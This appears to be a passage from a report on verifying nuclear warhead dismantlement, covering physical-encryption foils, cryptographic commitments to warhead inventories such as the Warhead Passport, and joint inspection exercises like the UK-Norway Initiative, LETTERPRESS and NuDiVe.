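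Vavrek and colleagues propose that the host also place plates of warhead materials, in secret amounts, in front of the item. The inspector could then estimate only the total amount of each material in the item and plates combined, which gives her an upper limit for the item. With the plates in place, the foil would no longer have to be secret. The researchers left the plates out of their own experiment to keep the signal strong.

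The shape of the item may be at risk too. Fichtlscherer and colleagues, who include Kemp, studied what an inspector could learn from many single-detector readings. Each reading is the average share of rays that get through the object:

reading = average over all directions of e^(−A)

Here A is the total absorption along one direction. A single value of A does not determine the object's shape or mass. But the researchers simulated 1,030 readings from different positions around an object, added 1% noise, and recovered a solid ball and two objects made of nested shells.

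They made the task easier by assuming that the objects were perfectly round and that the inspector knew where the centre was, which left only a few dozen unknown densities. They also left out the foil, the resonances and the beam's range of energies. They therefore did not break the MIT encryption, but they showed that a single detector does not by itself keep the geometry secret if the inspector can take enough readings.

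This problem is hard to eliminate. Fichtlscherer and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a complete set of such readings fits only one object. This helps the inspector, because no hoax of a different shape could match the reference warhead in every reading, but the complete set also determines the design. The host therefore has to allow enough readings to catch a hoax but too few to reconstruct a warhead.

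The gap looks comfortable for a single item, since Engel and Danagoulian cite earlier work in which two or three random orientations were enough. But if a treaty covered 350 warheads of one type and the inspector measured each at three random orientations, she would have 1,050 readings of the same design. One foil used throughout would add very few unknowns to the whole set, while a new foil for every orientation would add new unknowns each time. The host would be wise to change the foil for every orientation and to limit the number of readings per design over the life of the treaty, including repeats after failed measurements. Nobody has yet worked out what that limit should be for a realistic warhead behind a foil.

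Kemp and colleagues described their foil as a "provably secure cryptographic hash". Some of them made weaker claims in later papers. Vavrek and colleagues wrote that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector receives the encrypted spectra and not just a yes or no. Engel and Danagoulian did not claim that their version was zero-knowledge either. They aimed to protect most useful information, but not necessarily all of it.

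The more modest description fits the physics better. The signal from a foil changes only slightly when the item changes slightly, unlike a cryptographic hash. The signal also depends on the design, whereas the expected counts in the Princeton protocol do not. The design stays hidden because the inspector does not know the details of the foil. Even if every measurement used a new foil, she would still learn an upper limit on the item. Only a weapons laboratory can judge whether that limit is harmless, because the answer depends on the real design.

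Some researchers have returned to computational methods. Kowitt and colleagues mention a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on physical encryption with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol that uses deep learning. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* applies homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a neural network on encrypted data without decrypting it. Mathematical encryption like this can offer much stronger guarantees than a foil, but it protects a measurement only after a computer has recorded it. The host and the inspector would again have to trust the electronics between the detector and the encryption.

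## Cryptographic commitments to a warhead inventory

A host can protect a list of warheads with cryptography from the start, because compiling the list requires no detector. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), written by a committee of American scientists, describes the most detailed version as a table with one row per warhead, giving its serial number, type, status and location. Inspectors would eventually need that much detail, because a host can easily falsify a bare total. But an adversary could use the same table as a target list. This risk is greater for a state with a few warheads on land, but the committee considered it minor for the United States and Russia, because neither could reliably destroy the other's submarines at sea.

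Russia declined to discuss even a confidential exchange of warhead totals when the United States offered a draft agreement in 1995. If states wait until they trust each other, they lose years in which they could have recorded what they built and dismantled. The committee proposed that the host hand over a complete list of its warheads early, in sealed form, and reveal its contents gradually.

### Sealing a record

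The host can seal a record with a hash, the kind of one-way code that also protects the punched-card templates. A hash function always turns the same message into the same code, often 256 bits long, whatever the length of the message. With a good function, nobody can find two messages with the same code. To commit to a record m, the host picks a long random number r and publishes

C = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment, the host reveals r and m, and the inspector calculates C again. The commitment is hiding if C tells the inspector nothing about m. It is binding if the host cannot find a different record that also fits C.

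Without the random number, an inspector could guess the warhead records. If there are 10 types, 50 sites with 20 bunkers each, 5 statuses and 10,000 serial numbers, only 500 million records are possible. An inspector with a good graphics card could hash them all in about a second and look for matches. With a 256-bit random number, she would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each possible record.

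A commitment must stay binding for as long as the agreement lasts. The 2005 study used the SHA-1 function as its example and described cheating it as computationally infeasible. Researchers cited by Philippe, Glaser and Felten in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* later produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 code. This does not by itself break old commitments, because finding a second record to match an already published code is much harder. But a host that knew the method early could have prepared two records with the same code before committing. Philippe and colleagues suggest making new commitments with additional functions as soon as doubts arise.

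### An example with four warheads

Suppose a host has four warheads. The random values and codes here are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Secret record | Random value | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serial 4471, type A, Northfield, bunker 3 | 83F2 | 7C1E |
| 2 | Serial 4472, type A, Northfield, bunker 3 | 1B9D | E05A |
| 3 | Serial 5108, type B, Eastport, bunker 1 | C644 | 29D7 |
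| 4 | Serial 5109, type B, Hillside, workshop | 5A70 | B3F8 |

The host hands over the last column and keeps the rest. The inspector picks number 3. The host reveals that record and its random value but keeps the other three records secret. The inspector hashes the record with its random value and gets 29D7, so she knows that the host fixed the record before she chose it. She then goes to Eastport and looks in bunker 1 for an item with serial number 5108.

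If record 3 were false, the host could try to put a suitable object in the bunker before the inspector arrived. The National Research Council therefore has the inspector name a site first. She chooses a bunker or a code only after the host has stopped all movement at that site.

An inspector can test whether listed warheads exist by asking to see the warhead behind a record, but this cannot reveal unlisted ones. To find those, the inspector picks a bunker, asks for all its records and counts the warheads inside. In the study's example, a host declares 500 bunkers with ten weapons each but has doubled the number in 100 of them. Checking ten bunkers at random would expose this about 90% of the time. These checks would never find the same 1,000 extra weapons if the host kept them at an undeclared site.

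### Escrowed declarations

The 2005 study also considered encrypting each record with its own key, which the host would hand over to open that record. An encrypted record still contains all the data, so an adversary could store it and hope to break the cipher later, whereas a hash code is too short to contain the record. With either method, the number of sealed records reveals the number of warheads unless the host mixes in dummy records.

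Philippe and colleagues developed the idea for North Korea, which had reason to fear that a full declaration would guide an American attack if talks collapsed. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and make a commitment for each point, stating what is there or that the point is empty. They then hash the commitments in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. North Korea could bring that code to the talks on a piece of paper. To open one point, it would reveal the entry and the 18 neighbouring codes that link it to the final code, without revealing the rest of the map.

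Each entry has layers, so the host can reveal that a site stores weapons while keeping the number of warheads sealed until just before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the host made the commitment after receiving it.

The map also lets inspectors check for missing sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could require North Korea to reveal the map's entry for those coordinates. If the entry was empty, a special inspection would follow. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would push the host country to declare everything at the start. The pressure is limited by the inspecting country's intelligence, though, and each request shows the host which places that country is watching.

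The scheme suits a freeze, in which the host agrees not to move anything between sites. It could also help with the lack of a trusted reference warhead. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, point out that a state that commits to its records now could later use them to show where a particular warhead has been. A host planning to cheat decades from now would have to start falsifying its records today.

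### The Warhead Passport

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", which adds a record for each event in a warhead's service, such as a journey, a repair or a change of custody. Each record gives the time, place, status, operation, staff involved and identifiers of some replaceable parts, along with the code of the warhead's previous record. This links the records in a chain, so the host cannot alter an old one without breaking every later link.

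The host hashes each field of a record with a separate random value and combines the hashes in a small Merkle tree. At agreed intervals, the other side may issue a data challenge, asking the host to open chosen fields of a chosen record. Until then, the other side can't tell which commitments belong to the same warhead.

Opening only some fields of a record can also reveal information that remains sealed. In the proposal's example, the United States opens the operation (maintenance), the location (Pantex) and the link to the previous record. Because both sides know the rules for successive records, Russia can infer that the sealed previous record had the same location and the status "inactive". Negotiators would have to consider what combinations of answers reveal.

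With each commitment, the host sends a succinct zero-knowledge proof, a short file showing that the hidden record follows the agreed rules. For example, recorded times must run forwards, the location must be on an agreed list, and a journey must take a plausible time. If a blizzard delays a train for a day, the host cannot produce the normal proof and must flag an exception and explain it. The other side can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

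The published rules do not include a limit on the number of warheads. Each proof covers only one record and the one before it, so proving that a total stays under a ceiling would take a further proof covering all current records at once. The 2025 design also hides how many warheads the host is tracking. The James Martin Center, an American research institute, published a version a few months earlier in which the host seals each warhead's history under a single code. The other side can count these codes, which makes that version more useful for a treaty with a ceiling.

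Neither country would want to rely on a hash function that the other had designed and might have weakened on purpose. The Passport therefore runs an American function and a Russian one on the same data and writes the two codes side by side:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x)

To swap a record, a cheat would need a second one that matches both codes, so the commitment stays binding if either function is sound. Keeping the record hidden requires both functions to be secure, because anything the Russian function leaked about an American record would be exposed in the joined codes. Simply joining the codes therefore means that the inspector doesn't have to trust the host's standard, but the host still has to trust the inspector's. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations, which are meant to preserve every necessary property as long as one of the two functions has it.

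The proofs also require trust in public parameters that the two sides create in advance. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs, so the two sides would have to generate the parameters jointly, using a procedure that stays secure if at least one side is honest.

### What the prototype did

The Center showed an early version to 25 American officials and specialists in December 2022. According to *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023), the team invented 50 passports, half American and half Russian, checked them against several dozen rules and prepared 50 data challenges.

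The 2025 prototype ran 151 test cases on a rented server. Preparing and generating one proof took about 37 minutes, mostly because the two national hash functions require a lot of computation inside such proofs. Checking a proof took less than 25 milliseconds. Records added at 10,000 a day for 30 years would fill only about 22 gigabytes, but the host would need about 260 such servers running all day to produce proofs at that rate. A nuclear-armed state could afford this. A hash function designed for such proofs would greatly reduce the work, but neither country has adopted one as its standard.

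These results show that the calculations are practical, but they provide little evidence of how well the system would resist cheating. The data were invented, neither country's real database was connected, and William Moon, who led the technical team, said at the demonstration that adversarial testing still had to be done.

### From a record to an object

A proof that records obey the rules does not show that they describe real warheads. The prototype's proofs, for example, were about warheads that never existed. A host also knows the rules, so it could write a consistent history for an empty container.

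*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* treats the two countries' own inventory databases as accurate. It argues that a state keeps them accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous, and that a second, false database would be costly and might contradict satellite observations. The first reason is convincing for the database a state uses itself, but it does not show that the state would enter the same database into the treaty system.

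Data challenges give some protection against invented records. If the inspector's country once watched a train leave a storage site, it can ask about that day without saying why. A host that invented its records would have had to guess years earlier which events the other side had seen. But *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that satellites can track warheads much less well than missiles, and that Russia disguises warhead shipments as normal rail and road traffic. Late updates would also give the host time to adjust its story. Moon expected updates 30 to 90 days after an event, while the 2025 design calls for a commitment as soon as the event occurs.

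At the 2022 demonstration, someone asked whether a host could swap warheads for other items. According to Brown, the answer was that Russia also tracks training warheads and containers, and that its staff do not open a container to check what is inside. The record of a warhead therefore ultimately depends on the signature of a defence ministry representative, who signs for the container when the warhead goes in.

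In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) try to close part of this gap without touching the warheads. Warheads move only between certain sites, on equipment reserved for them, so sensors on the cranes, trucks, railcars and gates would record each movement, and inspectors would compare the records with the passports. A host with secret warheads would then have to hide handling equipment and guards as well as stores.

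This would make large-scale cheating harder and provide evidence from outside the database. But the sensors sit on the host's equipment, so the inspector must authenticate them, and they would record a crane lifting a convincing dummy just as they would record it lifting a warhead. The passport also ends when the military hands a warhead over for disassembly, so it cannot show that the warhead was taken apart. Pomper and colleagues include optional checks for the presence of a warhead, which they class as highly intrusive.

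Each claim about a record therefore needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| The host has not changed the record | The commitment |
| The record fits the one before it | The zero-knowledge proof |
| An object is where the record places it | A visit while movement is frozen |
| It is the same object as last time | A tag, a seal or unbroken custody |
| The object is a warhead | Provenance, or a template or attribute measurement |
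| Other objects at the site are not warheads | A neutron detector, or a look inside |
| No warheads exist elsewhere | Challenge inspections, intelligence and accounts of past plutonium and uranium production |

An agreement might not need all of these. The National Research Council reasoned that under a simple ceiling on warheads, a host has little incentive to pass off a dummy as a warhead, because the dummy would count against its limit. Inspectors could then let the host identify its warheads and focus on checking that the site holds no others. The equipment for this check is largely ready. According to GAO, American laboratories tested it in a treaty-like exercise in 2021, whereas the US nuclear security agency rated the newest template system at medium maturity in 2023.

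Once a treaty rewards dismantlement, the incentive reverses, and a host has a reason to declare fake warheads. It could list dummies in its first declaration with plausible histories, then dismantle them years later in place of real warheads. An early commitment would make the dummies look more credible, so inspectors should measure some of the listed items soon after the host commits, before it has anything to gain from dummies.

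Matching a record to an object is easiest when the claim is that something is absent and anyone can see that it is. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that a state could limit its silo-based missiles without a treaty. The state would publish a protected declaration, select silos with a public source of random numbers, and use satellite images to show that those silos were empty. The method does not work for warheads in bunkers, because satellites cannot see inside.

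Finding undeclared warheads remains the hardest task. The commitment helps only by preventing a host from claiming, after a hidden warhead is found, that it was on the list all along.

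## Inspection by states without nuclear weapons: the UK-Norway Initiative and the International Partnership

The Warhead Passport was designed for two countries that already know how to build nuclear weapons. Most countries don't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep it that way. If an inspector glimpses a design detail in a Russian plant, Russia has suffered a security breach, and if the inspector is Norwegian rather than American, Russia and Norway may also have broken the treaty. Two weapon states could agree to reveal a few secrets to gain more confidence, but a host with Norwegian inspectors cannot reveal any that concern weapon design.

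An inspector from a state without nuclear weapons also starts with less knowledge. The officers who inspected weapons in Field Test 34 had just had a refresher on American designs, but she may never have seen a warhead. She will therefore find it hard to tell a strange object from a normal one, or a reasonable refusal from an evasive one.

States without nuclear weapons still want a part in verification. Article VI of the treaty asks all its members to work towards disarmament under "strict and effective international control". Hoibraten (2011), presenting the Norwegian case, concluded that disarmament is the responsibility of every member, with or without nuclear weapons. These states also have a practical reason to take part, because if only weapon states check each other, everyone else has to take their word for the result.

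Britain had studied warhead verification on its own since 1998, and in 2005 it offered to work with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and a group of Norwegian experts began by reviewing the British research. According to Cliff and colleagues, the group found that the British researchers seemed to have started partly from the technology at hand instead of from what inspectors needed to know, and had written little about human error. The group also noted that government scientists in the weapon states had done most of the work on information barriers among themselves. Other states might therefore distrust a barrier even if it worked perfectly, so the group wanted those states involved early in the design.

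In 2007 the two countries began the UK-Norway Initiative, the first joint research on dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Four Norwegian research institutes worked with the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the laboratory responsible for British warheads. VERTIC, the London organisation for which Cliff and colleagues wrote, took part as an independent observer. The project had two halves, a jointly designed information barrier and a set of procedures, called managed access, for letting people without security clearance into a secret facility without revealing its secrets.

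The two governments had somewhat different aims for the project. Norway was looking for a useful role for a state without nuclear weapons. According to Cliff and colleagues, an important aim for Britain was to show such states how difficult verification is, and workable inspection procedures would be a bonus.

### Dismantling an imaginary bomb

In the exercises, the fictional Kingdom of Torland had ten bombs of a type called Odin and invited the Republic of Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland, the weapon state, and Britain played Luvania. Reversing their real roles made leaks less likely, because the Norwegian hosts had no real weapon secrets to reveal, and it let each side see the problem from the other's position. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium pit.

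In December 2008 the British inspectors toured a Norwegian nuclear site that the planners had set up to represent a weapons laboratory, and negotiated what they could do there. They asked to measure the bomb outside its container, so that the result would apply to the bomb and not to another object in the container. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

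The dismantlement followed in June 2009 and took several days. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) gives the procedure:

1. The inspectors searched the empty rooms for radioactive material with gamma and neutron detectors. Using both made it harder to hide something behind shielding. They then sealed places where material could leave.
2. The information barrier confirmed that the gamma rays from the bomb's container matched the declaration.
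3. The hosts dismantled the bomb out of sight. The inspectors scanned all people and equipment crossing the boundary, except for sealed containers that the hosts declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
4. After each stage, the barrier checked the container that supposedly held the pit. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive.
5. The inspectors sealed the pit's container, followed it to a monitored store and searched the rooms again.

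The hosts supplied the seals, and the inspectors added glue containing glitter to each one. To check a seal later, the inspectors switched back and forth between old and new photographs on a screen, so that any change in the glitter would show up as movement.

The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, searched them with metal detectors, gave them numbered notepads, and read their notes before releasing them. The hosts also planned stricter controls, but the exercise did not go as smoothly as planned.

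| Measure | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Host staff take all measurements | Stop inspectors from recording secrets | After a misunderstanding, the inspectors took them all |
| Escorts for the inspectors | Limit them to agreed activities | Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts and took unsupervised measurements |
| Covers over sensitive tools | Hide secrets | Inspectors could not rule out a hidden container under a cover |
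| Seals on rooms and vehicles | Show whether anyone has opened them | Some peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal |
| Written plan agreed beforehand | Settle disputes before the visit | Much was still open, and many British players had not read a late addition |

The inspectors nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole process, and the hosts reported that they had protected their national security. The hosts' claim is hard to assess because Torland's secrets were imaginary. In Field Test 34, classification specialists counted every secret that came into view, but nobody could do the same for the unsupervised measurements in this exercise.

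The inspectors' confidence is hard to assess too, because the hosts never tried to cheat. Cliff and colleagues attribute part of that confidence to how open and cooperative the hosts were. Afterwards the participants identified several moments when a host could have removed material or faked a result. They questioned whether a host would take the risk, since it could not have predicted these openings and they were unlikely to recur. That is a fair point about one visit, but a host that expects dozens of visits could prepare in advance and wait for an opening.

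Norway and the United Kingdom accepted that the inspectors had no way to confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The hosts had supplied part of its service history, but a host can easily forge documents. The two governments call this the initialization problem, which is the same problem as finding a trusted reference warhead. They concluded that states without nuclear weapons could contribute to the chain of custody, but they could not say what role such states might have in confirming that an object is a warhead. The distinction makes sense because an inspector can check a seal without knowing anything about the object behind it.

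### A host that puts security first

In December 2010 the two countries returned to their real roles. Staff from the Atomic Weapons Establishment and the defence ministry played Torland in a low-security building on an Establishment site. The Norwegian inspectors included people with experience of chemical weapons inspections and nuclear safeguards. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests instead of offering help.

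The Norwegian inspectors only had to familiarize themselves with one storage building and test some seals. They asked for plans of the site, a satellite position reading, details of how the bombs would travel, and the dimensions and construction of the container, but the hosts refused all of these requests. The hosts allowed two visits, each limited to four inspectors and 75 minutes, and cited explosive and radiation safety as the reason for the limits. The limits also made the inspectors easier to control.

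The inspectors and the hosts understood the word "facility" differently. The inspectors thought they had 75 minutes in the room with the container. The hosts had meant 75 minutes in the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing, so changing used up much of the inspection time.

The seals also caused trouble. The inspectors chose two sets at random from the hosts' supply and took one away to dismantle. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to watch until the seals were on the container. Both sides lost sight of the bag at times.

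The Norwegians left without fully understanding the building. They could not work out how a host might divert material from it or fake a radiation measurement there, so they could not design a monitoring plan. The initiative concluded that a cooperative host could speed up inspections and raise confidence. The planners had changed the site, the staff and the hosts' instructions together, so the exercise cannot show how much each change mattered. It does show that a host can give inspectors very little information without cheating, and a host that was cheating could behave the same way and give the same reasons.

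Hosts cannot always explain their refusals, because the explanation may be secret too. In 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom warned that answers that are harmless individually can become sensitive when an inspector combines them. They suggested that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen the whole list. This is sensible for the host, but it leaves the inspector unsure which requests will be granted until late in the negotiations.

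*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, offers a partial solution, which is to ask why each piece of information is secret. A host cannot give a warhead's design to a state without nuclear weapons. But a building's layout is secret mainly because it would help an intruder, so a host could show it to inspectors under a promise of confidentiality and change its guard arrangements to compensate. On this view, a host could lawfully have given the Norwegians much of the information they lacked in 2010.

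### The joint information barrier

Britain and Norway jointly designed an information barrier, and each built a copy. A germanium detector feeds a small battery-powered unit, which shows a green or red light and then deletes the data. The unit consists of ordinary commercial modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any of them, and she can examine the removed parts. Even after a measurement, she could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

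The barrier showed a green light in all four measurements during the 2009 exercise. The task was easy because cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, 1,173 and 1,332 keV, whereas plutonium's useful peaks near 640 keV overlap. The designers had tested the barrier beforehand, but the hosts never presented a false pit for it to reject during the exercise.

By 2015 the barrier could measure plutonium in a laboratory. It tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed limit, much as the Los Alamos machine did. In the autumn of 2012 the team tried it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with European safeguards inspectors present. They then improved the analysis and tested again in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They also wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level language, and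 assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions. They wanted to find out which version would be easier for the other side to check.

The barrier has no mass threshold, although the Trilateral Initiative's designs had one. In the exercise, Torland declared only that Odin was a plutonium bomb, and an instrument can only check what the host has declared. A small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could therefore pass as a pit. A host could fix this by declaring a minimum mass far below the real one, but it would first have to agree to share even that with a state without nuclear weapons.

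The team also had to work out what a light means when nobody knows what is in the container. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the barrier wrongly rejects 5% of genuine items. If Torland presented all ten Odin bombs, the chance of at least one red light would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

An honest host would thus face a serious risk of a false accusation. If the parties allow repeat measurements to prevent this, a dishonest host also gets more chances to pass.

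Cliff and colleagues also point out that the detector measures the full spectrum before the barrier filters it, so someone could steal or alter the data between the detector and the barrier. The Norwegian partners knew every part of the joint design, but they would still have to check that the device in the room matched it. According to the 2015 working paper, the barrier is a research tool, and using it at a real site is likely to involve serious difficulties.

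### Trust and confidence

In 2009 the hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the days went by. Norway and the United Kingdom note that this also happens in real inspections and can help, as long as both sides keep some professional distance. They asked researchers at King's College London to study how this friendliness affects judgement. The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief that the other side means well.

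Trusting the hosts is different from having confidence in the inspection process. Inspectors may like their hosts and still be unable to detect cheating. A verification system has to let inspectors be sure of catching cheating even when they distrust their hosts completely. In a friendly exercise, inspectors can mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in the process.

From 2013 the Initiative and King's College ran six exercises with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The organisers controlled what technical information the students received and how the two sides treated each other, then used questionnaires, interviews and observation to see how the students' assessments changed. The organisers were still analysing the data in 2015.

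Britain and the United States ran their own mock dismantlement in 2010 and 2011. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily participants' confidence could be disrupted, even between close allies.

In the first of its two main reports, in 2010, the Initiative asked mostly for better tools, such as seals that take less time to apply, automatic comparison of seal photographs, and an information barrier that could test for more than the presence of a material. In the second, in 2015, it put more weight on the agreement under which they would be used. Inspectors cannot tell which measurements matter until they know what the treaty limits and how a building fits into the rest of the weapons complex. The parties should also settle definitions and procedures well before a visit, because a cautious host will restrict an improvised one so heavily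 that inspectors learn very little. Changes to a working plant may also need approval from the host's safety regulators.

The Initiative found that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable in practice, which partly supports Luke's objection to generic barriers. But it learned this by trying generic equipment in invented settings, and it recommended that other researchers continue to do so.

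### LETTERPRESS and the four-nation partnership

In December 2011 Britain and Norway held a workshop in London for the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons. Delegates thought inspectors would gain confidence more easily if they could follow more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement. Four years later Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which built on the UK-Norway Initiative and on earlier exercises by Britain and the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) documents the first 15 years of joint work between those two countries.

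The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership held its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons store, after two years of preparation. According to the partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the exercise covered the period between warheads' removal from deployment and their delivery for dismantlement. The players tested custody during storage and transport, and looked for ways to confirm that the host's declaration of the site's contents was complete. They also monitored simulated warheads that would stay in service and compared them with those due for dismantlement.

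This is more realistic than Torland's situation. A state that reduces its arsenal will usually keep some warheads and store both those and the ones it is giving up, so inspectors need to know that nobody swaps them. In *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) considered the multinational inspection body a success within the exercise and found that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. However, all four governments had planned the exercise together and wanted it to work.

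Hiroshima for Peace reports that the four countries then split their work between verification strategies and technologies, and planned to combine the results later, possibly in another exercise. They held that exercise at Sandia, where a building no longer in daily use stood in for a state's plant for building and dismantling nuclear weapons. About 40 people took part, according to an October 2024 notice from DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority. The inspectors monitored the plant continuously, rather than through separate visits, to check that the host was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons there. Continuous monitoring addresses a gap in the Odin exercise, where Luvania could follow the dismantlement of one bomb but could not tell whether Torland was building another.

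### The International Partnership

In 2014, the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, launched a much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). Officials from more than 25 countries, including 23 without nuclear weapons, came to its first meeting, according to NTI's *IPNDV Convenes in Budapest for Working Meeting*. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers, but neither became a partner.

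The Partnership began by dividing dismantlement into 14 steps, from taking a weapon off its missile or aircraft to disposing of its parts, and asking what inspectors could check at each. This gave countries with very different levels of knowledge a shared way to discuss the process. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants who worked through a dismantlement scenario on paper concluded that hard problems remained, but that existing ideas for technologies and procedures should make international monitoring possible.

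Later working groups dealt with declarations of nuclear weapons, the verification of reductions, and technology. In 2019 the Partnership began testing its ideas in practice with NuDiVe, an exercise led by Germany and France in which inspectors had to check that nobody diverted material during a simulated dismantlement. NTI describes two days of training, followed by three days in which the teams used real monitoring equipment and substitute radioactive sources. A separate team assessed both the hosts and the inspectors. France and Germany ran the exercise again in 2022.

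NuDiVe is well suited to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons, because they can check for diverted material without seeing the weapon. They need to confirm that all the radioactive material that went in came out in the declared containers. As in Norway, this check does not show that the object was a weapon.

NTI reports that Belgium led a separate measurement demonstration comparing ways to detect whether nuclear material is present or absent. Confirming its absence is often the more useful task for states without nuclear weapons, because the host has less to hide.

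The Partnership has lasted longer than the Trilateral Initiative did. CBRNE Central reported that 89 representatives from 24 countries and the European Union attended the Partnership's meeting in Ottawa in December 2019, shortly before its third phase began. It met in Australia in 2022 and in Budapest in 2023. By its tenth anniversary it had 30 partner countries, and NTI reports that more than 100 experts from 20 countries attended the celebration in Geneva.

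The politics around it have worsened. New START has expired without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, but WiredGov's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the latest failure partly to the war in Iran and partly to the reluctance of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to discuss disarmament seriously.

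Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and officials from states with and without nuclear weapons for three days to practise negotiating checks on warheads. In VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), they fear that the next negotiators will lack the skills they need if talks stay frozen, and they recommend that governments support the Partnership. Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes an April 2026 meeting in South Africa on building the same expertise in states without nuclear weapons. A panel of experts is due to present six memos on disarmament verification in Geneva on 10 December, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

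### What friendly exercises can test

Critics can fairly object that an exercise between friendly states with a mock bomb is weak evidence of how Russia and the United States would treat each other. Torland had invited its inspectors and had nothing to gain by cheating. In 2010, when the hosts were instructed to put security first, the inspectors learned far less, although the change of site and staff may also have contributed. A rival would have real secrets to protect, might be cheating, and would worry about how the inspectors' intelligence services could use every measurement.

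Supporters reply that the exercises find practical failures and train people, and the record supports both claims. Some failures, such as seals peeling off paint or a shortage of escorts, can happen whether or not the two countries are on good terms. Exercises between friendly countries also give a lower limit on the difficulty of inspection. If Britain and Norway can misunderstand each other about what counts as a facility, two rivals working through interpreters probably will too. It is much better to discover such problems in an exercise with a cobalt source than in the first week of a treaty.

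The training matters most for states without nuclear weapons, because they have no weapons laboratories to draw inspectors from. The 2015 working paper adds that many of these states already have people who know explosives plants and nuclear facilities and could advise on which restrictions to expect.

The exercises have not measured how often inspectors would catch a host who cheats, though measuring this requires neither a rival nor a real warhead. A referee could secretly tell the hosts to smuggle out the cobalt source in some runs, then compare the inspectors' verdicts with the truth, as Field Test 34 did with its hoaxes. This would take many runs. Even if inspectors caught the hosts in ten cheating runs out of ten, their true detection rate could be as low as 74%, since inspectors with that rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. LETTERPRESS took two years to prepare,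 so nobody will repeat an exercise of that size often enough. Organisers could instead test single steps, such as searching a room or checking a set of seals, many times in one day. The results would not show how a rival behaves, but they would give inspectors a better basis for confidence than the host's helpfulness does.

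## Why no treaty has used these methods to confirm warheads

The partners in LETTERPRESS and NuDiVe worked with mock weapons, and nobody has yet used any of these methods to confirm a real warhead under a treaty. VCDNP notes that no treaty has used even the attribute and template systems it considers somewhat mature. Inspectors have taken radiation detectors to missile bases under several treaties, and under one treaty they measured neutrons from real warheads. But no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object declared to be a warhead is one.

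### What inspectors have measured

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles, which carried three warheads each, but could keep the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one warhead. American negotiators worried that a sealed canister declared to hold an SS-25 might hide an SS-20.

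FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. In the summer of 1989, when the *Slava* measurement also took place, an American team visited one Soviet base with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. The team recorded the neutrons coming from the warheads through their canisters. Later inspectors compared their own readings with these benchmarks. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, regardless of the readings.

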